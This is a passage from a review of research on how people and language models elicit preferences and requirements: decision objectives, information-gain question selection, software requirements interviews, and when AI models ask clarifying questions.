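These figures may even overstate how well the students did, because some students counted loose matches. One counted "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" as a match for meeting senior managers.

However, ticking a box is easy, and people tend to agree with what an interviewer suggests. To check for careless answers, Bond and colleagues added mentoring other employees, an objective nobody had mentioned, to the internship group's rating task. It scored only 2.9, so the students were paying attention. But this doesn't show whether they had forgotten the other objectives or started to care about them only when they saw the list. If people often construct their preferences, both probably happened to some extent. The experiments also didn't test whether people with a fuller list make better decisions.

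Keeney had seen a similar pattern at Seagate, a disk drive maker that was setting up a software company. He talked to 12 executives for about an hour each, prompting them with topics such as customers and shareholders. Their combined list had 39 specific objectives, but the average executive mentioned only 14. The executives later agreed as a group that the full list represented what the company wanted. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the students' individual ticks, since an executive might go along with a colleague's objective without sharing it.

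An interviewer rarely has a master list for the decision at hand, but more general prompts can help. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports three later experiments in which people listed more objectives, of no lower quality, when they saw category names. Challenging people to do better also worked if it came with a warning that important objectives were missing. Sample objectives helped less. An assistant could therefore let Dana say what she wants, then ask whether anything else matters to her about her mother's health, her own time or her siblings. Category names also seem less likely than a list of ready-made goals to lead her to state goals that aren't her own.

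### Three kinds of question from a language model

A language model can write prompts like these for almost any subject. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) compared how well a model's questions and people's own descriptions reveal what people want. They call their approach generative active task elicitation (GATE). Each of the 388 participants spent up to five minutes conveying their views on one of three subjects, then judged a set of test cases. The researchers had GPT-4 predict those judgments from what the participant had said.

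| Task | What participants had to convey | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Article recommendation | Which online articles they would like to read | 16 articles |
| Moral reasoning | When, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread | 28 situations |
| Email validation | What a valid email address looks like | 54 addresses |

GPT-4 also asked the questions, in one of three ways. In the first, it asked open questions, such as what hobbies the person enjoys and why. In the second, it asked yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" In the third, it invented edge cases for the person to judge, such as whether someone may steal bread from a large company that would never notice.

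Even in the version with open questions, GPT-4 chose every question and the instructions told participants not to ask their own, so it was not an open conversation. The researchers had tried letting people talk freely with a model, but it repeated itself, became incoherent, or followed the latest remark and lost track of the task. Current models would probably do better.

For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. In the article task, two more groups said whether they would read each of a series of real news items. One group saw randomly chosen items, and the other saw items taken in turn from 15 clusters of similar articles, to cover a wide range.

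GPT-4's score on each test case was the probability it had given to the person's actual answer. If it predicted with probability 0.8 that someone would want to read an article, it scored 0.8 if they did and 0.2 if they didn't. The researchers averaged this over the test cases, subtracted GPT-4's score before it knew anything about the person, and tracked the gain minute by minute. Their main measure was the area under that curve, which is larger when the gain comes earlier. Suppose two methods both end with a gain of 0.10 after five minutes. If the first method's gain rises steadily throughout, its area is ½ × 5 × 0.10 = 0.25. If the second's rises steadily to 0.10 in the first minute and stays there, its area is 0.05 + 4 × 0.10 = 0.45.

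On this measure, the results differed by task:

- **Articles.** Open questions did significantly better than written descriptions and both kinds of labelled examples.
- **Stealing bread.** Open questions and written descriptions did about equally well.
- **Email addresses.** Open questions did better than written descriptions, but only the edge cases were significantly better than no information at all.

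The email result depends as much on the descriptions as on the questions, because GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the descriptions than without them. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". People can recognize a valid address without being able to state the rule they use, and judging an edge case requires only that they recognize one.

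GATE's advantage looks smaller under other ways of scoring. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that GATE beat written descriptions in seven of ten settings when scored by area under the curve, but in six of ten when scored by the final result. Yes-or-no questions beat written descriptions in every setting. In the 2025 version, differences in the final score were not always significant, so part of GATE's advantage is that it learns faster.

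The results also depend on which model interprets the answers. When the researchers gave the same transcripts to GPT-4o, open questions still came out clearly ahead for articles but fell behind for email addresses. GPT-4o took careless answers more literally. One participant had said that an address doesn't need a period after the @ sign, then accepted "user@domain.edu". GPT-4 had predicted this correctly, but GPT-4o expected the participant to reject the address. GPT-4o's reading was less sensible, since the participant hadn't ruled out a period.

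Participants generally found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so. Yes-or-no questions and edge cases were especially easy. Participants who wrote descriptions also overestimated how well these covered their preferences. In the article task, they rated the coverage 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test articles but only 3.9 afterwards. Like the business students, they hadn't noticed what was missing. A user who has left out a good deal may therefore sincerely answer "no" when an assistant asks "is there anything else?"

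If questions shape preferences, GPT-4's questions might have changed people's later answers to the test cases. Li and colleagues compared the share of people who said yes to each case after answering GPT-4's questions with the share who said yes after writing a description, and found no such effect. This suggests that the questions didn't consistently push people toward one answer. But the shares could also stay the same if the questions made some people stricter about stealing bread and others more lenient.

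A model can also keep asking about whatever a person mentions first. When the researchers tried Mixtral, a model with freely available weights, one participant said they loved post-apocalyptic fiction. Mixtral was still asking about it more than ten questions later, when the participant asked to talk about running instead. Mixtral then asked how running builds resilience, perhaps in "real-world emergency preparedness". A list of topics would have prevented this, much as category names helped people list their own objectives.

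### Choosing the most informative question

GPT-4 had instructions to ask informative questions, but nothing calculated how informative they were. Statisticians have a measure for this, called expected information gain. It starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum runs over everything that might be true, and p is the probability of each possibility. Two equally likely possibilities give 1 bit of uncertainty and four give 2 bits. The expected information gain (EIG) of a question q is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that will remain after the answer:

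EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ p(y | q) × H(θ | y, q)

Here θ is what the interviewer wants to know, such as the person's preferences, and the sum runs over the possible answers y.

Suppose a shop's chatbot is helping someone choose a laptop. It assigns equal probability to four main uses: travel, video editing, games and writing at home. It can ask one of two questions, and we assume for now that buyers always answer correctly.

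| | "Do you need a separate graphics card?" | "Will you carry it around every day?" |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that mean "yes" | Video editing, games | Travel |
| Chance of "yes" | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Uncertainty after "yes" | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Uncertainty after "no" | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
| Average uncertainty left | 1 bit | 1.19 bits |
| Expected information gain | 2 − 1 = 1 bit | 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits |

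The chatbot should ask about the graphics card. The second question would settle the matter if the buyer said yes, but that is unlikely. After each answer, the chatbot would update the probabilities and compare the remaining questions again. Information gain counts every reduction in uncertainty equally, even if it would not change which laptop the chatbot recommends. Value of information counts only improvements in the decision.

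Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, built a system called OPEN that combines this calculation with a language model. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter to a reader of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance.
2. A statistical model represents the reader's preferences as a weight on each feature. It starts with a wide range of possible weights, widest for the features that GPT-4 ranked highest.
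3. The system considers pairs of imaginary articles, each with two of the ten features. There are 45 ways to pick two features, and so 990 pairs of different articles. The system picks the pair with the highest expected information gain.
4. GPT-4 turns the pair into an ordinary question with two sample articles, and the reader picks one.
5. The statistical model updates the weights, and the system returns to step 3.

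The update allows for inconsistent answers. If the reader's weights give article A a total of a and article B a total of b, the model's probability that the reader chooses A is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), which is 73% when A leads by 1 point. A surprising choice therefore shifts the estimated weights without ruling out any set of weights.

The researchers compared this with other ways of asking, using about 40 people for each combination of questions and predictions. After five minutes of questions, each person chose one article from each of 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. As in the GATE study, methods scored higher if they learned quickly.

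OPEN's questions led to better predictions than comparisons that GPT-4 wrote without the calculation. Keeping track of the weights also helped, since the statistical model predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the same answers.

However, when GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions did far better than either kind of comparison. One reason may be that a choice between two options can provide at most 1 bit of information, while a reply such as "I follow tennis and space, and I avoid politics" covers several features at once. OPEN still performed best overall, because its statistical model more than compensated for the narrower questions. That model can't process free text, so the experiment couldn't combine it with open questions. This combination looks like the most promising approach, and Handa and colleagues suggest it as future work.

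People were also poor judges of their own priorities. When the researchers had users rank the ten features by importance, the rankings didn't predict their choices well. One difficulty is that a ranking doesn't show how much more one feature matters than another. Dana might rank her mother's comfort above her tax bill and still decline to spend another $500 a month to make her mother more comfortable.

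OPEN also can't find a preference that depends on something outside its ten features. Direct File had the same limit with tax rules outside its fact graph. If length weren't among OPEN's ten features, the choices of a reader who mainly wants short articles would appear inconsistent. Asking one open question before the system fixes its features might reveal such a preference.

*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (ICML 2025) describes a method that doesn't need an explicit list of features. The method trains a language model to predict a person's future answers from their earlier ones. To evaluate a possible question, the system simulates answers to it and calculates how much they would reduce its uncertainty about the person's other answers. The method beat the alternatives in a game of 20 questions, in opinion polling and in assessing students. The game and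 the student assessments concern things that are already settled, a hidden object and what a student knows. Opinion polling is closest to finding out what someone wants, but even there the aim is to predict the person's other answers, not to help them make up their mind.

### Experts and novices

The laptop calculation assumed that buyers know whether they need a separate graphics card. Suppose instead that the buyer is a novice who answers correctly only 80% of the time, whatever the intended use. After a "yes", the chances are 40% each for video editing and games, and 10% each for the other two uses. That leaves 1.72 bits of uncertainty, and so does a "no". The expected information gain from asking about the graphics card therefore falls from 1 bit to 0.28. The question about carrying the laptop, which anyone can answer, still provides 0.81 bits, so the chatbot should now ask it first.

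Randall, Terwiesch and Ulrich's *User Design of Customized Products* compared these two kinds of question for products that customers design themselves. In a parameter-based system, users specify the product's features directly. In a needs-based system, they describe their needs, which the system translates into features. Experts did better specifying features, and novices did better describing their needs.

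The experts' result is probably due to their having already translated their needs into product features. A video editor who knows exactly which graphics card she wants loses precision if she can only say that video matters a lot to her. Novices depend on the system to do this translation, and they are the least able to notice if it does it badly.

Research on recommender systems has produced similar findings. *Effective user interface designs to increase energy-efficient behavior* cites earlier studies which found that people can save more energy at home when the way a system interacts with them suits their knowledge of the subject. In OPEN's user study, the system learned much less when some participants had to interpret the chosen comparison from a bare table of features, without GPT-4's wording or sample articles, even though it chose the questions with the same calculation. One participant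 reported being "thoroughly confused".

Most people who turn to a tax program, a triage line or a legal aid office are novices in the subject, which is a reason to ask about their needs rather than about features. Dana couldn't answer "Do you want to itemize?", which is a question about features, but she could easily say what she has been paying for. An assistant can't always tell from someone's vocabulary how much they know, though. Dana used the tax term "claim" without knowing the rules behind it, and a customer who asks for a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory may be an engineer or may just have seen an advertisement. A single question about what the laptop is for would usually show which.

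## Software requirements: free chat or an interview guide

Suppose the owner of a hair salon asks a developer for online booking. She may not mention that a stylist can serve someone else while a customer's dye sets, because everyone at the salon knows it. If the developer never finds out, the program will block out time that the salon could have sold.

A system's requirements are the things it must do, and an analyst usually interviews the client about them before development starts. Some requirements follow from circumstances, such as how long dye takes. Others are goals, such as how the booking page should look, which the owner may not have thought about yet. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (Shen, Singhal and Breaux, 2025) explains that people can become less aware of how they do their work as they get better at it.

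### What designers want from clients

*If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 11 designers at 10 firms. One designer described clients who say "We make steel, just make something cool" and promise complete creative freedom, but don't mean it. The designers need some facts for every project, such as the budget and the deadline, but one thought that a questionnaire with the same questions each time would fail because the point is to have a dialogue.

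The researchers then built four versions of a 17-question form for clients to complete before meeting a graphic designer. Two versions used a chatbot and two didn't. Within each pair, one took only free text and the other added choices, such as color palettes and pairs of opposite adjectives. Fifty people, each pretending to be a client, tried one version. They rated the chatbot versions less efficient and less dependable than those without a chatbot, and the versions with choices less dependable than those with only free text. People felt about equally prepared whichever version they used.

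Answers were clearer with the chatbot, especially when it offered choices. But "clear" meant readable, complete sentences, so an option written by the model would score well no matter who picked it. Paludan and colleagues report that the answers were no more detailed or relevant.

When the researchers showed the form to seven of the firms, one designer asked for more questions that make clients reflect and fewer that make them define the solution. This fits the earlier finding that novices do better when they describe their needs than when they specify a product's features.

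### A short prompt and a long one

Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, gave GPT-4o two prompts for interviewing clients. In the short prompt, which was three sentences long, they told the model to "bombard the stakeholder with questions", one or two at a time. The long prompt added a five-step guide based on research into good interviewing. Participants, mostly computer science students, played the client in 33 interviews after reading a description of a hair salon or a ski resort.

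With the short prompt, the interviews brought out 61% of the requirements fully and another 13% partly. The long prompt did no better, and the difference was not significant. With the long prompt, reviewers noticed fewer interviewing mistakes, such as overlong questions or a missing summary. But 29% of its questions were templates with a detail filled in, compared with 13% for the short prompt. In addition, 43% of its questions built on the client's answers or introduced a new idea, compared with about 60% for the short prompt.

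But suggesting new ideas can lead the client. One question offered appointment reminders and loyalty programs, and a client who says yes may only be going along with the suggestion. Korn and colleagues noticed that such suggestions sometimes changed the direction of the interview.

The long prompt may have led to no more requirements because it explained how to conduct an interview but didn't list what a booking system needs. The model also didn't always follow the guide. When participants seemed short of time, it ended the interview quickly and could skip standard closing questions, such as who else the analyst should talk to.

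### Measuring what free chat misses

In *REQELICITGYM*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a test of how much an interviewer finds out. They took 101 detailed descriptions of websites and wrote a vague opening request for each, such as a request for a site that searches stocks and generates reports. The details missing from these requests are the implicit requirements, 632 in all, or about six per website. Each concerns interaction (how people use the site), content (what it shows) or style (how it looks).

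A simulated client has a list of implicit requirements for a website and reveals one only when a question is relevant to it. If a question concerns something that isn't on the list, the client replies that it doesn't matter. The interviewer can ask up to 20 questions, one at a time. The main score is coverage, the share of the listed requirements that the interview uncovers.

The best of the seven models, DeepSeek V3.2, averaged 0.32, and the others scored between 0.08 and 0.19. GPT-5.2 nearly always used all 20 questions but scored only 0.13, less than one requirement per website, so asking more questions doesn't help much if they are about the wrong things.

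No model uncovered more than about 1% of the style requirements. The models had instructions to find missing requirements, but they hardly ever treated appearance as one. The result is probably weak evidence that style is hard to ask about, since designers have standard ways of doing so, including the palettes and adjective pairs in Paludan's form.

A second score is higher when useful questions come early. A question that uncovers something earns 1 point if it comes first, 0.63 if second and 0.5 if third, and the total is divided by the best possible total for an interview of that length. An interviewer that asks one useful question and stops therefore gets the maximum score. Letting the models reason before each question raised this score for all seven but lowered coverage for four.

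### A map that picks the topic

Another paper by the same group, *From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), describes OntoAgent, which uses a stored map to determine what to ask and a language model to word the question.

The map has three levels. Experts supplied the top level, which consists of interaction, content and style. A language model then read sample website descriptions and added features, such as search or login, and details of each feature, such as how to sort search results. The interview works as follows:

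1. The program ranks the branches of the map by how closely they match the client's opening request.
2. Before each question, it ranks the remaining details in the current branch again, using the conversation so far, and picks the top one.
3. The language model writes a question about that detail to fit the conversation.
4. If the client rejects a feature, such as a login, the program drops the other questions about it. After several rejections in one of the three top-level areas, it asks whether anything else there matters, and drops the whole area if the client says no.

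The table shows the share of implicit requirements that OntoAgent and each plain-chat prompt uncovered on the same 101 websites. The plain-chat prompts were the LLMREI prompts and one based on a list of interviewing mistakes that Shen and colleagues had compiled.

| Interviewer | All | Interaction | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | 13% | 19% | 13% | Under 1% |
| LLMREI, long prompt | 38% | 56% | 50% | 5% |
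| LLMREI, short prompt | 39% | 59% | 51% | 9% |
| Prompt with mistakes to avoid | 52% | 70% | 65% | 17% |
| OntoAgent | 69% | 74% | 64% | 55% |

Most of OntoAgent's advantage over the best prompt is in style. It did slightly better on interaction and no better on content, although the paper's text describes it as best on all three. The scores for plain chat are identical to those of GPT-5.2 in the earlier study, but the paper lists the model as GPT-5.1, so the researchers may have reused old results.

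When the researchers added OntoAgent's parts one at a time, the map alone raised coverage from 13% to 41%, barely more than LLMREI's three-sentence prompt had achieved. Coverage rose to 58% when OntoAgent also ranked the branches by the opening request, to 64% when it ranked them again during the interview, and to 69% when it dropped unwanted topics. Building the map from 15 sample websites of each type instead of five raised coverage to 73%, but with 20 the useful questions tended to come later.

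The map made the choice of model less important. Six of the models from the earlier study also ran with OntoAgent on the same websites.

| Model | Free chat | With OntoAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 64% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 68% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15% | 63% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32% | 55% |

DeepSeek did best in free chat and worst with the map. All of these models have successors, which may ask better questions unaided.

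The map was unusually well suited to the test. Its three top-level areas are the same categories the benchmark uses to sort requirements, and the sample descriptions came from the same collection as the test websites. The researchers kept the two sets separate, so the map contained no answers, but it did contain the kinds of detail that the collection's authors usually specify. A developer building something unusual would have no such collection to learn from.

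The benchmark probably understates how much a free conversation would find because, unlike people, its simulated client never volunteers information. LLMREI's short prompt fully brought out 61% of the requirements from students but only 39% from the simulated client. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the students' requirements included things a client might mention at the start, while the benchmark counts only what the opening request left out.

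Dropping topics could be riskier with real clients, who may say that nothing else matters only because nothing comes to mind.

The only test of OntoAgent with people involved six students, who played clients in the salon and ski resort scenarios. They rated its effectiveness at 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.1 for the next best interviewer. They also found it the most adaptable, so the map didn't make the conversation feel rigid. The study reports only ratings for these interviews, not how many requirements they uncovered.

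### Keeping track for a human interviewer

A program can also keep the list of topics while a person asks the questions. *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews* (Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux, 2026) describes a test of this in 43 interviews about apps the interviewees used. In 21 interviews, untrained interviewers had an AI-written script, a display that marked off topics as they came up, and suggested follow-up questions on request. In the other 22, interviewers with an hour of training used scripts they had written themselves.

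The interviewers with AI covered 86% of their scripted questions, and the others covered 69%. Those with AI covered fewer topics (9.6 against 14.5) but asked about three times as many follow-up questions on each. Part of this difference comes from the scripts, because the AI had grouped a similar number of questions into half as many topics. The interviews with AI were also much longer, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the training.

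The interviewers' opinions are more informative about which part helped. Of the interviewers, 86% found the topic display useful, but only 48% found the suggested follow-ups useful, and they used only a fifth of the suggestions word for word. They seem to have wanted help remembering the list of topics more than help talking to the client. The adaptive interviewer in the psychiatric experiment had a similar running checklist.

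### Questions that users can answer

Even a complete list of questions is of little use if the client can't answer them. The mistakes Shen and colleagues identify include asking technical questions, asking clients for solutions and asking things a particular client could not know. The salon owner can say how far ahead her customers book, but she probably can't say how often the program should synchronize its data. OntoAgent's main test could not reveal this problem because the simulated client had a written answer for every requirement that counted.

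Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which missing details matter and which ones users can supply. They took reports of software problems for a coding agent (a language model that edits and runs code) to fix, and had GPT-5 rewrite the reports to leave out certain kinds of information. Across 700 shortened reports, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

To find out which omissions did the most harm, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict success from the information that remained, then estimated how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction. Details of the error, such as the exact message, contributed most, followed by guidance on how to write the fix and then a description of the correct behavior. This order is tentative because the uncertainty ranges overlap.

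The researchers argue that the details people most often omit aren't the ones that matter most. In the text, 65% of the vague reports they examined lacked the expected behavior and 33% lacked error details, but in their table the two percentages are swapped. If the table is right, the most commonly missing detail is also the most useful one, and asking about whatever people usually leave out would be a good strategy.

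They counted a question as answerable if the shortened report lacked the answer but the full report contained it. This is a rough test, since people often know more than they write. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see, copy or run:

| Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|
| "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
| "Share the stack trace" (the record of where the program failed) | "What is the middleware execution order?" |

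The researchers then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask questions that were answerable, relevant to success, specific to the problem and not already answered. They tested it on 250 shortened reports, with GPT-5 answering as the user.

| Who asked the questions | Tasks solved | Average number of questions | Share answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
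| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI's main advantage over GPT-5 was that it needed about 40% fewer questions, since it solved only three more tasks. For a report about stray spaces in a PDF, CLARITI asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output. GPT-5 asked whether the spaces were explicit or came from "TeX glue", a detail of the typesetting software that few users could check.

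When the researchers trained CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions, it solved only 24.4% of tasks, hardly more than with no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions lower performance by cluttering the agent's instructions. That may be true, but the share of answerable questions had fallen only from 37% to 34%. GPT-5 nano had the same share and solved 29.6%, so something else about the questions probably got worse too.

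A user may also answer a question confidently and be wrong. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, includes a task in which the agent asks which year the user means. All four simulated users chose 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, so every attempt failed. When given the original request, the agent succeeded without asking a question.

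The agent could have avoided this by checking which years the site covered before asking. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test in which coding agents question a simulated client, instructs the agents to inspect the existing code and documents first, base their questions on what they find, and avoid opening with a generic questionnaire about the whole project.

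## Everyday requests to an AI assistant: what clarifying questions change

The interviewers in the software tests asked questions because researchers had told them to. Without such instructions, language models usually answer straight away, even when a request leaves out most of the information they need.

### How seldom models ask

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, measured what clarifying questions change with a benchmark called VagueBench. They started with over 100,000 requests people had typed into a commercial assistant and kept 4,930 that were detailed enough to break into parts. Language models listed the goals and details in each request, then wrote two vaguer versions of it. One original request was for a summary of an article in five bullet points about the economic implications. The version with an unclear goal keeps the bullet points and the focus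 but doesn't mention a summary. The vaguest version is "Help me work on this article".

The table shows how often models responded with a question to 250 requests in each version.

| Model | Unclear goal | Goal unclear and details missing | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
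| Qwen3.5-27B, with an instruction encouraging questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, after training | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

Two graduate students judged 100 of the vague requests. Each wanted a clarifying question for at least 96% of those with an unclear goal and for all of the vaguest ones. But they saw the complete request next to the vague one, so they knew what was missing. A model receives only the vague request, and "Help me work on this article" doesn't show whether the user has five bullet points in mind or no format at all. The students' answers confirm that the requests lacked something important, but people who saw only the vague version would probably have asked less often, though surely still more than 2% of the time.

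These models all have newer versions, and the rates depend heavily on the set-up. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which tested agents on long tasks, found much higher rates for some models. GPT-5.2 asked for clarification in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Yet GPT-5.2 succeeded less often than Claude (3% against 11%), though the two models differ in many other ways.

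*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 computer tasks. Each model ran in four harnesses (the software that manages an agent's context and tools). How often agents asked for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models, so how often a model asks in one product is a poor guide to how often it will ask in another.

Agents also had trouble when they couldn't tell that information was missing. When the goal was unclear, they completed the task 57 percentage points less often than with full instructions. When the restrictions were unclear or missing, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that followed the restrictions fell by 73 points. If the instructions don't say that a file is off limits, an agent has no reason to ask about it. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would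 mainly have helped them finish tasks, and that most violations of the restrictions would still have happened.

### Why models answer at once

Developers train assistants partly on human ratings, usually by having raters read a conversation and rank several possible next replies. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this makes models reluctant to ask clarifying questions. Such a question contains no answer, and a rater who doesn't see what follows can't tell how useful it would be.

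Suppose half the people who ask which team won the football championship mean soccer and the other half mean American football. An answer about soccer satisfies half of them. Asking which sport they mean lets the assistant satisfy everyone one turn later. But a rater with soccer in mind will probably prefer the soccer answer to the clarifying question, because the answer is already complete and correct.

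To remedy this, Zhang, Knox and Choi compare replies only after the user has answered the question and seen what the model says next. If a question and a direct answer do equally well, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions. Compared with rating single replies, this improved answers by 4% to 5% on F1, used here to measure how well they matched what different users wanted. The result supports the explanation, but the gain is modest. The experiments also used simulated users and small models, so they can't establish how much of the leading assistants' tendency not to ask questions comes from ratings.

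If training does discourage questions, models should be able to recognize vague requests even when they don't ask about them. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found some evidence of this in ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the same questions, none asked for clarification more than about 5% of the time. But most were worse at recognizing clear questions, so part of their success came from a tendency to call questions ambiguous.

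The VagueBench results support the same conclusion. An instruction encouraging questions made Qwen ask far more often but did not improve its judgment about when to ask. With the instruction, it asked about complete requests slightly more often than about requests with an unclear goal.

Training did improve its judgment. Zhang, Bao and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. Another model, which can see the missing facts, writes several possible questions for each point in a conversation.
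2. A simulated user answers them. A question that doesn't match a missing fact gets a reply such as "I haven't decided yet".
3. Each question earns a score for the facts it brings out immediately, plus a score for the final answers that later turns lead to.
4. The model learns to favor questions that score above the average for the same point in the conversation.

If three questions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, they are 1.22, 0 and −1.22 standard deviations from the average. The training weights each question by e^(A/β), where A is this distance and β is a constant. With β set to 1, the best question gets nearly 12 times the weight of the worst. The second part of the score credits a question for an answer that comes several turns later, which a rating of a single reply can't do.

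After training, the model's answers also covered more of what users wanted. The score for this, another F1 measure, rose from 0.38 to 0.67 for the vaguest requests and from 0.49 to 0.64 for those with an unclear goal. Zhang, Bao and colleagues attribute these gains to the questions. However, the score also rose from 0.58 to 0.74 for complete requests, where the model hardly ever asked anything, so training must have improved the answers in some other way too. Only the vaguest requests gained clearly more than the complete ones.

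The simulated user also answered every relevant question, and its preferences never changed. Zhang, Bao and colleagues acknowledge that a real shopper may form or change preferences during the conversation.

### How current products ask

Some of the reluctance to ask is deliberate. Anthropic's *System Prompts* contains the instructions that Claude receives on its website and in its apps. The April 2026 version, for Claude Opus 4.7, states that when a request leaves out minor details, people typically want "a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first". Claude should ask first only if it can't answer otherwise, for example because an attachment is missing. It should also look for the information with its tools before asking, and try to ask no more than one question per reply.

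This makes sense for much ordinary chat. Someone who wanted bullet points and got paragraphs can say so and have a new version within seconds. It works less well for Dana, who can't tell that an answer about her mother is wrong. The instructions don't explain Claude's low rate on VagueBench, though, because they don't apply to the developer interface the researchers used.

A wrong guess about what the user needs wastes more time when the assistant then spends half an hour reading web pages. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the research mode may ask clarifying questions before it starts, and users can then edit its proposed plan.

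*IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much clarifying questions reveal about what a user wants. The researchers removed details from research requests and added hidden wishes inferred from the scoring guides for the finished reports. The questions built into OpenAI's research mode uncovered 7% or 11% of the hidden wishes, depending on which of the paper's conflicting definitions is right. For Qwen's research mode, the figure was 6% or 9%. The figures are low partly because of the test's design, since a real user might not have had all the wishes in a scoring guide.

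OpenAI's clarifying questions raised the overall report score from 36.6 to 40.3 on one set of 50 tasks but hardly changed quality on another. Qwen's questions gave a smaller improvement on the first set, and on a third set they lowered the score for how well the reports fit the user from 5.7 to 4.6.

Users may find it hard to tell when a research assistant should have asked a clarifying question. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) made requests vaguer by removing limits such as the period or place, or by replacing technical terms with general ones, and gave them to three research agents. The reports met fewer of the original requirements, and the agents usually gave no sign that anything was missing. But the reports' citations supported the text as well as they did when the requests were specific. A user who checks the sources could therefore find no problems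 in a report that answers a different question from the one they meant. The study didn't include commercial research modes, which may ask more clarifying questions.

Other products give the model a tool for showing questions on the screen. In Anthropic's version for developers, Claude can ask one to four questions at a time, each with two to four options, and the developer can add an "Other" choice for free text. Claude uses the tool most in plan mode, where it reads the existing code and asks questions before proposing changes. OpenClaw, a system for running AI agents, adds a free-text "Other" answer to ordinary decision questions. LangChain's *ASK USER TOOL DESCRIPTION*, from a toolkit for building agents, describes questions where the user picks one or several options, again with "Other", and questions that take only free text.

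These tools combine structured interviews with open conversation. The model chooses the topics and wording during the conversation, but the person mostly answers by choosing options, as on a form. That saves typing, and "Other" leaves room for an answer the model didn't foresee. The format doesn't help someone who can't judge the options, such as the salon owner in one of Anthropic's examples, who is asked whether her mobile app should be cross-platform or native.

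### What being asked does to the user

A good clarifying question can improve an assistant's answer and still make the user less careful with it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran an online experiment with 180 people. Half answered two clarifying questions before the assistant replied, and the other half got a reply without any questions.

Each person worked through three of six everyday decisions: buying earbuds, buying a smart lock, buying a car, planning a trip to New York, finding an apartment and arranging a group dinner. Each decision had three parts, each combining a stated requirement with a preference the person could choose. For the smart lock, one requirement was installation within a week, and the matching question was whether the person would rather install it themselves or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about two of the three parts.

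One of the three replies met every requirement. The other two each broke one requirement but still followed any preference the person had given. For example, a reply might follow someone's wish to install the lock but recommend one that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so people could find the mistake by checking the reply against them. They then either accepted the reply unchanged or marked the parts they wanted changed and wrote a request.

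| | No questions | Two questions | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the reply | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds | .003 |
| Time spent evaluating it | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds | .024 |
| Accepted unchanged, all replies | 46% | 60% | .024 |
| Accepted unchanged, correct replies | 61% | 76% | .039 |
| Accepted unchanged, faulty replies | 39% | 52% | .034 |
| Named the mistake in a faulty reply | 38% | 30% | .14 |
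| "The assistant understood" what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | .020 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | .043 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | .009 |

The effects were 0.54 standard deviations for reading time, 0.42 for evaluation time and 0.38 for acceptance, which psychologists would call small to medium. The groups didn't differ significantly in general trust in the assistant or in how often they opened the sources.

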